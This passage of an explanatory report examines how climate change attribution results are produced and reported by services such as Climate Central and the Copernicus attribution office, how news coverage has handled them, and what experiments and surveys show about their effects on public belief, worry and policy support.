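The online map covers the previous day, the current day and the next two, according to Climate Central's *New index reveals influence of climate change on local weather*. Where a forecast error could change the score by two levels or more, the map shows no score until observations arrive. Broadcasters can download finished graphics or load the data into their own weather systems. CBS News' *Climate Shift Index* is a standing page for the local audience. Climate Central has since added versions for sea temperatures,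 humid heat and tropical cyclones.

Television forecasts air every day, even when nothing dramatic has happened, so the index gives a slow trend a regular place in the news. But the score measures a change in odds and is a poor guide to danger. In the tropics and near oceans, where temperatures vary little, a modest departure from normal can score very high. A pleasant evening on a Caribbean island could score 5 on the same day that dangerous heat in a more variable climate scores 2.

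### The Copernicus attribution office

Public weather services are also making attribution routine. Otto, Kew and colleagues explain in *How to Provide Useful Attribution Statements* that people expect these services, as government bodies, to say what part climate change played in a disaster. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, held a workshop in Prague in 2017 to plan an attribution service, according to the Climate Centre's *European ‘eyes on Earth’ agency preparing operational climate-attribution service* (2017).

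The service itself was announced eight years later. *Europe to Launch Service to Measure Role of Climate Change* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, put its budget at about 2.5 million euros over three years. Copernicus planned to offer two assessments a month, each within a week of the event, and to publish results by the end of 2026. Its director, Carlo Buontempo, said there would be "an attribution office operating constantly" for the first time.

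*Copernicus Operational Extreme Event Monitoring and Attribution Service* (McCarthy, Philip and colleagues, 2026) describes the office, which has staff at four European weather services. The staff aim to produce a factsheet within five business days, with longer analyses for slower events, and to use several attribution methods. The service also includes a web tool for exploring trends in extreme weather.

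Two assessments a month would make 24 a year, compared with an average of nine or ten a year from World Weather Attribution, which has completed more than 100 studies since 2014. An official source may also persuade editors who distrust a group so open about wanting attention. But a factsheet every two weeks will be less of a novelty than the first rapid studies were.

### How journalists covered a much-studied drought

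Shannon Osaka, who studied attribution at Oxford before becoming a climate reporter at The Washington Post, says attribution results no longer seem new to some readers. In *How do journalists portray extreme events and climate change?*, Osaka divides the coverage into three phases. Around 2011, American newspapers still reported that nobody could link a single event to climate change. They then covered attribution as a new science with many caveats. Most climate journalists now know rapid studies well and report them often, although more conservative outlets almost never do.

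The California drought of 2011–17 belongs to the middle phase. Most extreme events receive one to three attribution studies, if any, but Osaka and Bellamy's *Natural Variability or Climate Change?* lists 11 prominent ones for this drought. It classifies five as finding a human influence, four as finding none and two as uncertain.

Much of the disagreement arose because scientists measured different things. Some studied the lack of rain, while others included the heat that dried out the soil. One team concluded that rainfall was the main driver of drought but that warming accounted for 8% to 27% of its severity in 2012–14. Both findings can be true, as with the Russian heatwave of 2010.

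In earlier research, Osaka and her colleagues found 26 articles about the drought in which attribution was a major or minor topic, and 22 of them included disagreement or uncertainty. More research had given reporters more disagreement to cover. A 2014 Los Angeles Times article, for example, reported on one study that found a role for global warming and another that did not.

Osaka suggests that rapid, collaborative studies can reduce this kind of coverage. They probably can, because one team combines several methods and publishes a single answer before other scientists publish theirs. But if those scientists would have reached different answers, the early result makes the science look more settled than it is.

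### How often heatwave stories mention climate change

Painter and colleagues searched 20 of the most visited news sites in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK for articles about the heatwaves of 2019. The Reuters Institute's researchers studied coverage of India's 2022 heatwave in four languages. *Climate Solutions and Climate Attribution in Extreme Heat Press Coverage* (Hopke and Wozniak, 2025) examines coverage of the British heat of summer 2022. *Three in four UK newspaper articles on record-breaking heatwave didn’t mention climate* (Vowell, 2026) counts articles published over one week. It was produced for the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank that supports cutting emissions to net zero.

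| Heatwave | Counted by | Articles that mention climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Four European countries, June–September 2019 | Painter and colleagues | 11% of 2,447 |
| India, 2022 | Reuters Institute | 3% to 14% |
| UK, June–August 2022 | Hopke and Wozniak | 53% in The Guardian, 21% in the other UK papers studied |
| UK, 22–28 June 2026 | Vowell | 28% of nearly 2,500 |

In the 2019 sample, 50 articles cited one of World Weather Attribution's two reports, or 19% of the articles that mentioned climate change and 2% of all articles about the heatwaves. Many of the rest were about travel delays, what to wear, or how celebrities were coping.

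The articles that made the link usually made it well. Only 5% used language of direct causation, often about the warming trend rather than the heatwave. Of the 219 quotes about the link, nearly three-quarters came from climate and weather experts, and only two denied or seriously questioned it.

The Indian results were more mixed. The Met Office and World Weather Attribution published studies of the heatwave in May 2022, and the Reuters Institute's researchers found that 18% of the English-language articles they analysed and 26% of the Hindi ones mentioned them. Yet 67% of the Hindi articles stated without qualification that climate change had caused the heatwave, compared with 19% of the English ones. The researchers partly blamed such errors on language barriers and a lack of resources. Reporters did regularly cover vulnerability and emergency responses.

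Newspapers differ widely in how often they link heatwaves to climate change. In 2019 The Guardian made the link in 62% of its heatwave articles, while the Dutch paper De Telegraaf made it in one out of 92. In June 2026 the share ranged from 6% in The Sun to 64% in the Financial Times, or 50 out of 78 articles according to Geographical. Hopke and Wozniak found that climate journalists were more likely to attribute the heat to climate change, whichever outlet they worked for. The Grimsby Telegraph, a local paper in one of the hottest parts of the country, published no articles that did so.

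*Have we reached a "tipping point" in climate change reporting?* (Wang and Downey, 2024) analysed 27,964 newspaper reports on heatwaves in six countries from 2010 to 2022. It found that newspapers increasingly connected heat with climate change, and that the practice spread from the Global North to the Global South and from left-wing papers to others.

The rise may have stalled in Britain. The link appeared in 27% of British articles in the 2019 study and 28% in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the earlier sample included broadcasters' websites and covered four months, while the later one covered nine newspapers for a week. The 2026 search also counted the word "climate" on its own as a link, so the true share may be lower than 28%. It did not record how many articles cited World Weather Attribution's study.

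American reporters mention climate change more often when they cover types of extreme weather that science links to it more strongly. In *The media is still falling short on climate*, Atkin and Samuelson found that 44% of 133 breaking news stories about extreme weather mentioned climate change. The share was 52% for heatwaves and 25% for extreme rain.

### A new story, or a line in an old one?

These percentages can't show whether attribution makes a hazard more newsworthy. A newspaper that planned ten stories about a heatwave might add a sentence about climate change to five of them. The share mentioning climate change would rise from zero to half, but the number of stories would stay the same. To show that attribution made the hazard more newsworthy, researchers would need to find more stories, more prominent stories, or longer-lasting coverage than there would have been without the study.

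The 2019 data are weak evidence of this. Articles that cited World Weather Attribution clustered around the release of its two reports, on 2 July and 2 August, with fewer in the days after. The second report came out after the July heat had passed, so it probably kept the heatwave in the news a little longer. But Painter and colleagues did not separate articles about the reports from those that only mentioned them. The Guardian had also linked the heat to climate change before either report appeared.

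Two American hurricanes, Harvey and Florence, allow a crude comparison. Scientists finished their attribution studies of Harvey months after the 2017 floods, but reporters had an estimate for Florence before it reached land in 2018, as the consumer group Public Citizen (2018) pointed out. The group still complained that the media had failed to connect Florence with climate change. The storms differed in too many other ways for this to prove much. The early estimate for Florence also turned out to be badly wrong.

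No published study appears to have compared the coverage of similar disasters with and without a rapid analysis. There are plenty of disasters to compare. World Weather Attribution notes that scientists have never studied some of the deadliest recent events, including Cyclone Nargis, which killed more than 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008. But teams choose disasters partly for their severity, and severe disasters attract reporters anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate how much the studies increase coverage.

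Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing events that just met a group's written criteria with events that just missed them. The Copernicus office could provide a better test by choosing at random whenever more than two events qualified in a month. Researchers could then count all the coverage each qualifying event received.

Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak (2026), in *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern*, analysed 1.2 million articles published by 2,481 online outlets in 22 European countries between 2014 and 2019. Unusually high temperatures led to more news about climate change, especially when they coincided with an event such as a UN climate conference, but the researchers warn that attention is hard to sustain beyond short news cycles. They did not examine attribution studies separately, so their result covers the effect of heat on the news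 whether or not an attribution study was published.

Climate coverage in the United States has fallen steeply despite the growth of rapid attribution. *Climate Coverage Plunges Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026), by the media watchdog FAIR, reports that the phrase "climate change" appeared in 2.4% of American online news articles in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025. In 2025 alone, online coverage fell by almost 32% and coverage on the main broadcast networks by 35%. Coverage might have fallen further without attribution studies.

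In Osaka's experience at The Washington Post, an attribution result by itself no longer attracts much interest from the paper's readers, and reporters now mostly use it as a line in a larger story. Journalists look for conflict and new angles, which another ratio for another heatwave may not provide. She thinks estimates of deaths and other harm could interest readers more.

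## What people believe after being told an attribution result

Researchers at Yale University have tested something close to Osaka's "line in a larger story". They gave people a short paragraph about extreme weather, added a sentence or more on how climate change had altered its odds, and asked what the readers believed. They were mainly interested in subjective attribution, which is a person's own belief that climate change caused or worsened an event, whatever scientists have found. The texts were assigned at random, so people who already worried about climate change were spread about evenly across the groups, and any sizeable difference between the groups afterwards was probably due to the texts.

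### Eight texts about one heatwave

Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves*, surveyed 3,902 American adults about two months after a heatwave had covered much of the United States in July 2023. Each person read one of eight texts:

- The pure control was a passage about cheetahs.
- The active control was a short description of the heatwave that did not mention climate change.
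- The standard message added that, according to scientists, climate change had made the high temperatures at least 5 times more likely. The figure came from Climate Central's Climate Shift Index.
- Another message gave the same increase as a percentage, "at least 400% more likely".
- A third gave it as a frequency: such a heatwave might once have come every five years, and now comes at least once a year.
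- The other three added an explanation to the standard message. One explained how the heat arose, one explained how scientists compare the worlds with and without emissions, and one did both.

The study includes the active control because a news story about a heatwave and climate change both reminds readers of the heat and tells them what role climate change played. Comparing a message with the cheetah text measures these two effects together, while comparing it with the active control measures only the effect of the information about climate change.

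The researchers asked the same questions before and after the reading, mostly on five-point scales, and reported the results as an effect size called d. This is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary:

d = (average after the message − average after the control text) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation were 1.2 points, a d of 0.17 would mean that the message had moved the average by 0.2 points on the five-point scale. With a d of 0.17 and answers that follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the message would give a higher answer than a randomly chosen person from the other group 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The team decided in advance that a d of 0.15 was the smallest effect that would interest them.

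Before reading anything, 53% of participants already believed that climate change had made the July heatwave "a lot" or "extremely" more likely. The percentage wording raised that share the most, by 6 points compared with the cheetah text (d = 0.17, 95% range 0.11 to 0.22). The standard wording raised it by about 1 point less. The team had predicted that the message with both explanations would do best. For heatwaves in general, it did have the largest effect, 9 points (d = 0.19), but that was only half a point more than the standard one-sentence message.

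The standard message had no detectable effect on support for government action. The frequency wording raised it slightly (d = 0.07), as did the explanation of how the heat arose. These gains need replication before anyone relies on them, because the team tested six messages on several outcomes and a few small effects could appear by chance. The team also measured support only by whether participants agreed that the federal government should do more to protect people from heatwaves caused by climate change. Someone could agree with that without wanting any cut in emissions.

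The active control also raised belief in the link, though less than the messages did, which surprised the researchers. The researchers suggest that the control reminded people of news reports that had already connected the heat with climate change. A map may also have contributed, since everyone except the cheetah readers saw Climate Central's map of temperatures that climate change had made more likely, although without its legend. And because participants had just answered a series of questions about climate change, some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

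### Heat and floods in three countries

*Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that the same group then ran in spring 2024, with 10,813 people in India, the UK and the United States. It used the cheetah text again and a new active control about the harm that heatwaves and floods do. Four other messages each added one sentence to that control, saying that, according to scientists, climate change had made either heatwaves or floods "at least 3 times" or "at least 200%" more likely in 2023, which are the same increase. These sentences covered a whole year of weather rather than one disaster, so the experiment tests event attribution less directly than the earlier one.

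Compared with the cheetah text, all four messages raised the share of people who thought climate change had made the year's extreme weather a lot or extremely more likely. The increases ranged from 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The largest effect was d = 0.19 in the UK and 0.18 in the United States. In India only one of the four messages had a detectable effect, probably because 82% of Indian participants already held this belief, compared with 59% in the UK and 55% in the United States. The small advantage of percentages in the first experiment did not reappear.

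With the three countries combined, the best messages had a d of 0.14 and the active control had a d of 0.06, so the attribution sentence accounts for only about 0.08. This difference is the more relevant figure for a newspaper, because someone reading about a flood is already thinking about floods, whether or not the article mentions climate change.

People who read that climate change had made floods more likely also came to believe more strongly that it had made heatwaves more likely. Reading about heatwaves had the same effect on beliefs about floods. People seem to have drawn the general conclusion that climate change makes the weather worse.

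Thomas-Walters and colleagues see this as good news for communicators, who need not worry much about wording. The result is less encouraging for anyone who wants public concern to follow the evidence. A sentence stating that climate change made floods at least three times more likely in 2023 convinced people about as well as the one on heat, even though the evidence is much weaker for floods and the sentence goes well beyond it. Readers could not tell a strong result from a weak one, so the accuracy of their beliefs depended entirely on whoever wrote the message.

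### The decline from belief to worry to support

The three-country experiment also measured worry, support for government action on climate change, and whether people would click a link to learn more. The values in the third column of this table again depend on the assumption that answers follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Largest effect of any message (d) | Chance that a message reader scores higher than a cheetah reader | Where the effect mostly arose |
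|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change made extreme weather more likely | 0.14 | 54% | UK and United States |
| Worry about climate change | 0.06 | 52% | United States |
| Support for government action | 0.03 | 51% | UK |
| Clicking for more information | None detected | – | – |

The effect on worry was less than half the effect on belief, and the effect on support was about a fifth of it. All three are below the team's own threshold of 0.15, though the effect on belief is only just below. The two smaller effects are still statistically significant because a sample of more than 10,000 people is large enough to detect very slight changes. Whichever text they had read, 3.2% of participants clicked the link to World Weather Attribution's website.

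Some decline is to be expected, because the added sentence was about likelihood, and a reader can accept it without feeling more threatened. Worry also depends on how safe people think they are, and support for a policy depends on its cost and on whether people trust the government to carry it out. Similarly, messages about the scientific consensus on climate change readily change what people think scientists believe, but several experiments have found no direct effect on support for policies, particularly among sceptics and Republicans.

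Worry rose mainly among Americans, whose support for government action did not detectably change, while support rose only among Britons. The message giving the increase in floods as a percentage had one of the two largest effects on belief but no detectable effect on worry or support. These results give no sign that belief led to worry and worry then led to support, though the effects are small enough that some of the pattern may be chance.

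Thomas-Walters and colleagues give two reasons why their figures may be too low. Participants stated their views before reading and may have wanted to stay consistent, and the messages were short, neutral and not written to win support for a policy. But the effects may be smaller outside the experiment. The team excluded 2,604 of the 14,173 people who finished the survey because they failed an attention check, whereas newspapers have inattentive readers too. The team also measured the outcomes right after the reading, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted until the next day.

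The experiment gives some reason to doubt that each attribution result a person sees adds as much as the first. If it did, the dozens people might come across in a few summers could have a considerable total effect, even though one sentence tells them very little. But the percentage message about heatwaves had a d of 0.19 among people who seldom came across extreme weather in the media, and 0.09 among those who often did. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that people in the second group had already heard the message and had less left to learn.

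Some messages also did less to convince people with personal experience of extreme weather, even though rapid attribution appeals to communicators partly because people who have just been through a disaster seem likely to be receptive. In the 2024 study, two of the messages had less effect on people who said the July heat had harmed them. In the later study, the percentage message about floods had an effect of d = 0.10 among people who reported recent extreme weather near their home and 0.18 among the rest. Before reading anything, 81% of the people with that experience already believed in the link, compared with 46% of the rest, so many of them probably had little room to become more convinced.

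### What readers make of the number

Surveys like these measure how far answers moved but reveal little about how people understood the text. Ettinger explored that in four online focus groups in the summer of 2020, using World Weather Attribution's results for the 2019 heatwave in Britain. The 13 participants were all from the Oxford area and already highly concerned about climate change, so their reactions can suggest ideas but can't show how the wider public would respond.

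Nine of the 13 participants found a specific number more persuasive and attention-grabbing than a general statement that climate change had played a part. One compared it to advertisements for shampoo that makes hair "4 times shinier". The comparison is a little uncomfortable for scientists, because it suggests that a number can impress people who don't know how it was calculated. Only three had heard of event attribution before.

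According to the University of Oxford's *Turning extreme weather events into teachable moments for climate action* (2021), participants responded unexpectedly well to the idea of a counterfactual world. The researchers had thought of it as a technical matter, but it led people to imagine alternative worlds and futures. It reminded one participant of *The Little Prince*, whose hero travels between planets. Another felt angry about missing out on the healthier world.

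Ten of the 13 people in the groups found "times more likely" easier to understand than the alternatives, and all 13 found "return time" unclear. But the wording people prefer isn't necessarily the one that changes their minds. In the Yale experiments, percentages did slightly better on one occasion and no differently on the other.

The size of the number also mattered. Climate change had made the heat in Oxford about four times more likely, and one participant said this "wasn't shocking enough", whereas 17 or 100 times would have been. That reaction gives communicators an incentive to emphasize large ratios, but for heat the largest ratios are usually also the least certain.

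Nobody in the groups wanted to hear about uncertainty. They found it confusing, and one person thought that a range of values made scientists sound as if they did not know what they were doing. But Ettinger cites other research in which stating the uncertainty either left trust in science unchanged or increased it, so scientists may not have to choose between honesty and persuasion.

When participants talked about what to do, they mentioned flying less and changing how they travelled. Nobody brought up any way of preparing for heat except air conditioning, and nobody distinguished the weather from people's vulnerability to it. The researchers had deliberately kept the subject out of the materials. A probability ratio seems to direct people's attention to emissions, even when a heat plan would save more lives next summer.

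Disagreement between studies caused a different problem in California. Osaka and Bellamy showed focus groups several attribution studies of the drought there that had reached conflicting conclusions. *Attributions for extreme weather events* (McClure, Noy and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the lay participants fell back on their earlier view that climate change was a secondary factor. Some came to doubt that the science could explain specific events at all.

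McClure and his co-authors think people find changed odds hard to accept because they differ so much from everyday explanations. People tend to look for a single, sufficient cause. They explain Einstein's achievements by calling him a genius, without mentioning hard work or luck. When buildings collapse in an earthquake, they blame the shaking and overlook poor design. In one of the few studies of how people explain extreme events of this kind, residents of California's Sierra Nevada mostly attributed wildfires to immediate causes such as lightning and arson. An attribution result is much less satisfying because it gives only a partial cause, one that made the event more likely.

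McClure and colleagues suggest comparing disasters with cancer, for which people more readily accept several causes. They also suggest stating plainly that an event would have been unlikely without emissions. That statement is accurate for the most extreme heatwaves but misleading for rain that has become twice as likely. Their essay relies mostly on research into how people explain events in general, and Ettinger's participants accepted the idea of a counterfactual world more readily than that research would suggest.

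Neither Yale experiment can show whether including a number makes a difference, because all ten attribution messages contained one. None simply stated that climate change makes heatwaves more likely, which reporters can write without waiting for a rapid study. If that statement worked just as well, rapid studies would still matter for accuracy but would add little to persuasion.

The experiments also did not test how people respond to findings that climate change played no detectable part, which Ettinger lists as a subject for future research. If a message raises concern whatever the finding, it cannot bring concern into line with the danger. Researchers would need to show that people worry more when told of a large effect than a small one, and that their worry does not increase when they are told scientists found no effect.

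### Backfire, and who is speaking

A message backfires when it moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended. Psychologists usually explain this by motivated reasoning, in which people interpret new information in ways that protect their existing beliefs. The Yale team saw no backfire in either experiment. In the American experiment, they looked separately at people they class as "Dismissive", who regard global warming as harmless, non-existent or a hoax. Thomas-Walters and colleagues report that all the effects in this group were in the intended direction, though some were too small to distinguish from zero.

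Dixon, Bullock and Adams of Ohio State University had reached a different result in 2019. The Conversation's *Extreme weather news may not change climate change skeptics' minds* describes how they recruited 1,504 people in autumn 2017, during the hurricane and wildfire season. Participants read a news story about hurricanes, wildfires or blizzards, whichever was most likely where they lived. Half of the versions emphasised the role of climate change and half omitted it. Readers then answered 11 questions about their resistance to the story, such as whether they had wanted to argue back.

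Climate sceptics, whether conservative or liberal, resisted more when the story emphasised climate change. They also judged the disasters to be less severe, while readers who accepted climate change judged them to be more severe, so the articles widened the gap between the two groups.

The Conversation's conclusion that reporting of this kind may make sceptics more sceptical goes further than the measurements, which covered readers' resistance to an article and how severe they thought a hazard was. A reader can resist an article and think a hurricane less severe without changing their mind about climate change. The effect could still be harmful, since people who think hurricanes are less dangerous may prepare less for them.

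The outcome measured is probably the most important difference from the Yale studies, which asked directly whether climate change had made the weather more likely. Dixon's participants also read more about climate change, in a news story built around it, while most of the Yale messages added a single sentence to a neutral paragraph. The Ohio State experiment took place while hurricanes and fires were in the news, whereas the American Yale study began two months after the heat. With so many differences, nobody can tell which one produced the backfire.

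The speaker may also matter. Every Yale message credited scientists, but Hai and Perlman (2022) found that a politician who linked wildfires to climate change lost the confidence of Republicans. This is a third kind of outcome, since Republicans were judging the speaker and not necessarily the science. So an elected official who needs residents of both parties to follow evacuation advice might reasonably leave the attribution to someone else.

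A public body may be a better messenger than a politician or a campaign group. Thomas-Walters and colleagues cite a finding by Howe and Shpeer that people consider messages about extreme weather and climate change more credible from the government than from a nonprofit. A factsheet from the Copernicus attribution office might therefore persuade more doubters than the same numbers from a charity. But the effect probably depends on how much people trust their government, so it may not hold everywhere.

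Together, the experiments make a general backfire unlikely when the claim is brief and names scientists as its source. The Yale studies had larger samples and measured belief in the link itself. In the three-country study, people with the weakest initial belief changed their belief the most. One heatwave message had an effect of d = 0.20 on them, compared with 0.06 on the people who were most convinced beforehand. The risk is greater when a whole article is about climate change, or when the speaker belongs to a political party the reader dislikes.

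### A game with money at stake

Apart from clicks on a link, the results so far are self-reported. *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events* (Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting, 2025) instead measured behaviour, testing whether knowing the cause of a loss changed what people did next. In the study, 3,031 people played an online game for money in which a loss could have a human or a natural cause. The instructions never mentioned the climate.

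The computer paired each player with a stranger. Both chose between a cautious action and a risky one, without knowing the other's choice:

| | Other player is cautious | Other player takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious player earns | $1 | $1 |
| A risk-taker earns | $3 | Nothing |

The computer also drew a ball from an urn with 60 green balls and 40 red ones. If the ball was red, both players earned nothing, whatever they had chosen. A risk-taker who earned nothing might have lost because the other player had also taken the risk, because the ball was red, or for both reasons.

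Everyone then played a second round with a new partner and a new draw. Players knew that the odds were unchanged and that about 40 in 100 people take the risk, so learning why they had lost the first round gave them no useful information about the second. The risky action also paid more on average. It paid $3 when the ball was green and the other player was cautious, for an average of 0.6 × 0.6 × $3 = $1.08, compared with 0.6 × $1 = $0.60 for the cautious action. A player might still prefer caution for reasons other than the cause of an earlier loss.

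But the cause mattered to the 614 players who had taken the risk and lost. Of those who learned that both players' choices had caused the loss, 45% switched to the cautious action, compared with 24% of those who learned that the ball had caused it and 32% of those who weren't shown the cause. Because the information had no practical value, Diekert and colleagues think that feelings such as regret, guilt or responsibility may explain the difference.

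The gap between 45% and 24% is the most convincing result, because informed players saw one of the two causes at random. The comparison with the 32% is somewhat weaker. In one version of the game, players had to pay to learn the cause, so some informed players were those who cared enough to buy the information.

When Diekert and colleagues offered to sell players the explanation, 68% wanted it, and about half of those were willing to pay something. Average bids from risk-takers who had lost were 7 to 9 cents, with a maximum of 50. Interest was higher between rounds than after the last one, when 59% still wanted to know what had happened.

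Attribution in the game was certain, however, while most real studies report only a change in the odds. The nearest equivalent in the game was a loss with both causes present, after which 34% of players switched, about the same as when nobody told them the cause. The match isn't exact, since either cause alone would have produced that loss. Still, the effect disappeared when players could attribute the loss to chance as well as to human choices.

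Players also had much more control than people have over the climate. Each round had only two players, and either one could rule out a loss from human causes by being cautious. Someone who gives up a car after a flood has no noticeable effect on the next flood. Players also had no reason to doubt the explanation they received, while many people distrust climate scientists or the outlets that report their work.

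Diekert and colleagues acknowledge these differences but believe that real disasters could provoke a stronger reaction, because losing a home hurts far more than missing out on a few dollars. They also note that many people already take voluntary action on climate change, even though each person's contribution is negligible, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. They propose a follow-up experiment in which the feedback is sometimes wrong. Players who preferred to blame chance would then have an excuse, as people do after a real flood.

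## Whether linking disasters to climate change raises lasting concern

The experiments measured beliefs and choices within minutes, but people may think about the cause of a real flood for weeks. To study longer-term effects, researchers have surveyed people who lived through disasters, and a few have also surveyed people before the disaster.

Suppose a river floods a town. One resident loses her carpets and blames blocked drains, so she has experienced the disaster without linking it to climate change. Her brother, who lives somewhere dry, makes a subjective attribution, blaming climate change after seeing the pictures without having read any science about it. A neighbour reads the scientific result that warming made the rain twice as likely. A rapid study can supply only the scientific result, and it raises concern only if that result changes what people believe about the flood and the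 new belief worries them. Surveys have mostly measured experience and subjective attribution, so the evidence on how scientific results affect concern is largely indirect.

### Experience, blame and support for policy

Floods hit much of Britain in the winter of 2013/14. Ogunbode, Demski and colleagues (2019) found in *Attribution matters* that people who had experienced the flooding saw climate change as a greater threat only if they blamed climate change for it. This is encouraging for rapid attribution, because a credible study linking a flood to climate change could make the people who experienced it more concerned about the climate.

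*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea in a much larger survey, of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Participants rated how far climate change had increased the impact of six kinds of extreme weather in their country, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The average was 3.8, so most people already made the link. Participants also rated their support for five policies. Of those surveyed, 82% strongly supported protecting forests and other land, but only 29% strongly supported higher taxes on fossil fuels, and 22% supported higher taxes on foods such as beef.

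The team used a risk model to estimate exposure, meaning the average share of each country's population that a hazard affected each year over the past few decades. They then examined seven hazards separately, adjusting for people's age, income and other characteristics.

People who blamed climate change more for extreme weather supported climate policies more, whichever hazard the team looked at. Living in a country more exposed to droughts, heatwaves, river floods, tropical cyclones or European winter storms did not predict support. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but both patterns disappeared when the team also accounted for each country's land area and general belief in climate change.

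The measure of support combines all five policies, so it is a weak test of whether people would accept any cost. Someone who strongly backed forests, clean energy and public transport but rejected both taxes would score 2.2 out of 3, not far below the world average of 2.37. However, the team got mostly similar results when they analysed the taxes separately.

Cologna and colleagues found that exposure to heatwaves and tropical cyclones mattered most to people who blame climate change, as the British finding about floods would suggest. But they found the reverse for river floods, droughts and wildfires, where exposure went with more policy support among people who put little blame on climate change. They suggest that people who blame it heavily already support the policies, whether or not their country floods.

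### How a country can be exposed and unconcerned

Three months later another global study, *Climate hazard experience linked to increased climate risk perception worldwide*, seemed to contradict the result on exposure. Fabian Dablander of the University of Amsterdam analysed answers from 128,093 people in 142 countries. People who had experienced a climate-related hazard in the previous five years were more likely than others in their country to call climate change a very serious threat. This held for all eleven types of hazard he examined. Experiencing a heatwave made about as much difference as having a university education, one of the strongest known predictors of awareness of climate change.

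The main reason for the difference is that Dablander compared people within a country, while Cologna and colleagues compared countries. Cologna's survey was anonymous and did not record where in a country participants lived, so the team could not tell who had been through a flood. When Dablander compared whole countries, he also found no apparent association between how many people had experienced hazards and how many saw climate change as a threat.

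Both patterns can hold at once, as two invented countries show:

| | Have experienced a hazard | Concerned, among those with experience | Concerned, among the rest | Concerned overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Country B | 20% | 70% | 60% | 62% |

In each of two countries, concern could be 10 points higher among people who have experienced a hazard. The country with twice as much experience could still be less concerned overall if something else, such as its politics or newspapers, had a larger effect. Real figures show similar contrasts. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025), people in Oceania were the most likely to report experiencing a hazard (more than four in ten), while South Americans were the most likely to see climate change as a very serious threat (nearly three-quarters).

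The studies also measured different attitudes. People can regard climate change as a serious threat without giving anything up, but supporting a petrol tax might mean paying more. Dablander's five-year window would also pick up a recent shock that an average over several decades would hide. Nearly everyone in the 68 countries had been through a heatwave or heavy rain at some point, so the countries differed too little on those hazards for the comparison to reveal much.

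Dablander had to rely on people's own accounts of what had happened to them, which don't always match weather records. In September 2018, Hurricane Florence struck the Carolinas and Virginia. Andrews and Smirnov (2020), in *Two-wave panel survey dataset on who feels affected by Hurricane Florence*, report that 37 of 46 participants in North Carolina said it had affected them personally. So did 10 of 114 in California, on the other side of the country. Some of those Californians may have had family in the storm's path, and *Global Public Concerns about Climate Change*, an analysis of 121 countries, found that knowing someone harmed by severe weather also predicts concern. But people who worry about the climate may also be quicker to feel that a storm has affected them. If so, studies that rely on self-reports would overstate how much experience raises worry.

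### Which comes first, the worry or the blame?

The same problem affects the link between subjective attribution and policy support more seriously. Someone who has worried about climate change for twenty years will readily blame it for a storm. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that support for climate policies may lead people to attribute the weather to climate change, as well as the reverse.

A single survey can mislead because people who already worry about climate change may be more likely to blame it for a disaster. Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 are already worried. After a storm, 40 of them blame climate change for it, as do 10 of the other 50, but nobody's level of worry changes. A survey would then find that 80% of those who blamed climate change were worried, compared with 20% of those who didn't. A researcher could conclude that persuading people to blame climate change would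 make them four times as likely to worry, although in this example it would have no effect.

Political views can produce the same pattern by influencing both answers. In the global survey, people on the left were more likely to blame climate change for extreme weather and to support climate policies. Researchers can adjust for political views only as well as a survey question measures them, and long-standing attitudes to environmental problems are harder to measure than age or income.

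The same doubt applies to Ogunbode's result. People who already felt threatened may have been more likely both to blame climate change for the floods and to say the floods had affected them. The most direct way to address this doubt is to survey the same people before and after a disaster.

### Opinion before and after a hurricane

Researchers at Stanford University, the National Center for Atmospheric Research and the State University of New York at Albany followed 3,513 people through three American storms: Hurricane Henri in 2021, Hurricane Ian in 2022, and an atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air) that drenched Southern California in 2024. *Subjective attribution, experiences, behaviors, and climate policy support during increasingly risky storms* (2026) reports that, on average, experiencing a storm did not change how much people attributed such weather to climate change.

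People who did attribute the storm to climate change were more inclined to act on the problem, as in the global survey. For some kinds of action, the link was stronger among those who had a bad experience in the storm. A damaging storm may therefore make existing beliefs matter more without creating new ones. The researchers also think that people decide quickly what to blame for an event. That would be a problem for rapid attribution, because even a study that takes only a week could come after people have made up their minds.

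Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States in late September 2024, five weeks before a presidential election. A team at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden had surveyed 1,155 Americans a month earlier, in areas the storm would hit and areas it would miss, and asked them the same questions again immediately afterwards. The team's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026) reports no change in their views on climate change, their concern about extreme weather, or their intention to vote for politicians who wanted stricter climate policies. Differences between Democrats and Republicans were far larger than any difference between affected and unaffected regions.

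Sofiia Skipor, one of the researchers, suggests that news coverage may help explain this, because it focused on how politicians and institutions had handled the crisis and said less about climate change. Timing may also matter, because people who answered immediately after Helene had probably not heard of the rapid study of it. That study existed by the second week of October, when World Weather Attribution's *Yet another hurricane wetter, windier and more destructive because of climate change*, written the day after Hurricane Milton reached Florida, drew on it. The survey is therefore good evidence that a terrible hurricane need not change minds by itself, but only weak evidence about what happens when scientists explain the hurricane.

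Many people near Hurricane Helene may already have linked hurricanes to climate change, so their views had little room to shift. An Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, conducted from 7 to 16 October, found that 42% held climate change entirely or mostly responsible for making recent hurricanes more severe, and another 26% held it somewhat responsible. About a quarter saw no effect. Without a poll from before Helene, nobody can tell whether the storm changed those figures.

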